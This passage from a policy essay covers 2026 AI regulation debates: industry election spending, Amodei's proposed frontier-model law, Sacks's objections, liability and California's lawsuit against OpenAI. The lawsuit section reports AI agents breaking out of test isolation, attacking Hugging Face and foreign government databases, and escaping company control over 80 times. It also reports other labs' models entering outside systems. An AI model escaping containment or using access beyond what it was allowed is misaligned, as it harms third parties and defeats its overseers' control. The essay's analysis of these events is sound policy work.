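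The industry has spent far more on elections than on lobbying. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million in donations before the midterms from AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and from individuals such as investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. The money went to super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections, and to groups that don't disclose their donors. The total shows how much these donors care about who writes the rules, but it doesn't separate money for stricter rules from money against them.

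### Amodei's proposals and Sacks's objection

On 30 November, three months after the letter, leaders of several AI companies asked publicly for the kind of limits that it lacks. Amodei's essay has the most detail. He outlines a law for frontier developers with five elements:

1. Developers would have to assess the risks of their models.
2. They would have to test the models and submit to audits.
3. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, with access much like an employee's.
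4. A speed limit would prevent models from building their own successors with little human control.
5. Governments would have a way to control the pace of the most advanced development.

*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the speed limit could be a 60- to 90-day wait before a new model may help develop the next one. Amodei also suggests that the government should be able to block a model's training or release. "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law," he writes.

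On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, and proposed that developers prove their safeguards before each new step. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global agreement to keep humans in control. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said the same week that there was "no path forward without regulation".

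OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all signed the August letter, so its leading signatories do not oppose all rules, at least in public. But companies risk little by asking for a law while nobody passes one. VandeHei and Allen point out that 11 weeks after Amodei's first essay on the subject, in September, there were no new laws and no real enforcement. The companies had signed only a voluntary agreement at the White House.

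Actions that put a company at a commercial disadvantage are better evidence of its motives. Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators who have employee-like access. It also delayed the start of training on its next model by six weeks and pushed back its release schedule. A company interested only in good publicity would be unlikely to give up six weeks in such a competitive market, though Anthropic could reverse such decisions at any time.

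David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape the rules to suit themselves. He argues that fixed costs weigh more heavily on small companies. If the required tests and audits cost $10 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on them, while a startup with $20 million would spend half. Sacks adds that such a system "does not work at all" for the many small custom models that businesses use.

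This is a serious objection to a law that covers everyone. It is weaker against a law limited to the few most capable models, which is how Amodei describes his proposal. But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models that anyone can download and alter. Criminals are especially likely to use those, so a law that exempted these models would protect startups but miss part of the threat described in the letter.

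*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks prefers to rely on product liability, under which a company can release a product without approval but may have to pay if it causes harm. Under the European Union's strict liability rules, which take effect on 9 December, an injured person has to show that the product was defective, but not that the company was careless. Liability avoids the delay of an approval system, but it only works if the victim can identify the product and somebody responsible can pay. A hospital attacked by an unknown criminal using a downloaded model may be unable to identify the model or find anyone responsible who can pay.

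Writers on both the right and left are suspicious of Anthropic's motives. Doescher (2026), in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, argues in the conservative Washington Examiner that the company can't afford to lose its share of an effective oligopoly unless its revenue keeps growing very fast. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, writes in the left-leaning New Republic that Trump is foolish to reject regulation but that Anthropic and OpenAI shouldn't design it.

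Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is willing to suppose Amodei's concern is genuine, but points out that Anthropic is winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public, with talk of a $30 trillion potential market. This is a better argument than accusing Amodei of lying, because someone can sincerely worry about a danger and still prefer the solution that keeps his own company ahead. Amodei acknowledges a related tension, because he thinks Anthropic can improve the industry's habits more easily as its leader, but that leading also speeds the industry up.

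Branch criticizes the signatories for leaving out binding rules, and Sacks criticizes Amodei for proposing them. If companies look selfish whether or not they ask for regulation, legislators can't use the companies' motives to judge which rules are good. They have to look at whom a rule covers, what it costs and who checks compliance, and they should also get advice on these questions from people outside the companies.

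### California's lawsuit

State officials were already asking who should be held responsible for the July attack when the letter appeared. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI on 24 August, three days before the letter. A coalition of 15 states also demanded transparency from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. OpenAI therefore had an obvious reason not to mention liability in the letter, although there is no evidence that the investigations influenced the text.

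On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable", saying that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Bonta alleges that the company misled the public about its safeguards and put growth ahead of safety. He also says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

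The complaint alleges other attacks by OpenAI's agents, including one on foreign government databases containing sensitive health information. It also accuses the company of obstructing the investigation by handing over mostly public material and redacted messages. No court has ruled on these allegations.

Bonta argues that OpenAI's practices are a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that harms or endangers the community. He wants a judge to order the company to change those practices and give up any profits they produced, Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. Bonta is also seeking civil penalties.

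OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit seemed to single out the company over a problem that every major AI developer had identified. He pointed to OpenAI's technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards and a new framework for recognizing when agents don't follow their instructions. OpenAI also says it has cooperated with Bonta's office and will continue to.

Pusateri has a point, since models from Anthropic and Meta also entered outside systems during tests. But Anthropic's models had a connection that someone had left open, while OpenAI's agents broke out of their isolation and the company had seen warning signs for weeks. Those differences matter to a claim about foreseeable harm.

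The complaint also says that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face, but according to OpenAI's technical report, the company's own alarm led it to contact Hugging Face. The difference doesn't help OpenAI much, because Hugging Face had already made the intrusion public.

Bonta and the signatories differ most on who should pay. The signatories want every organization to treat cyber defense as an emergency and governments to fund it. The complaint says the public shouldn't have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from AI companies' unsafe experiments. Both positions can be reasonable. OpenAI should pay for damage done by its escaped agents, but that would not protect a utility from a criminal who uses another company's model.

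The case could also lead companies to publish less about their incidents, because such reports can help an attorney general build a case. OpenAI has published far more about its incident than Meta has about its own. A legal duty to report serious incidents would make withholding information risky too, but the signatories did not ask for one.
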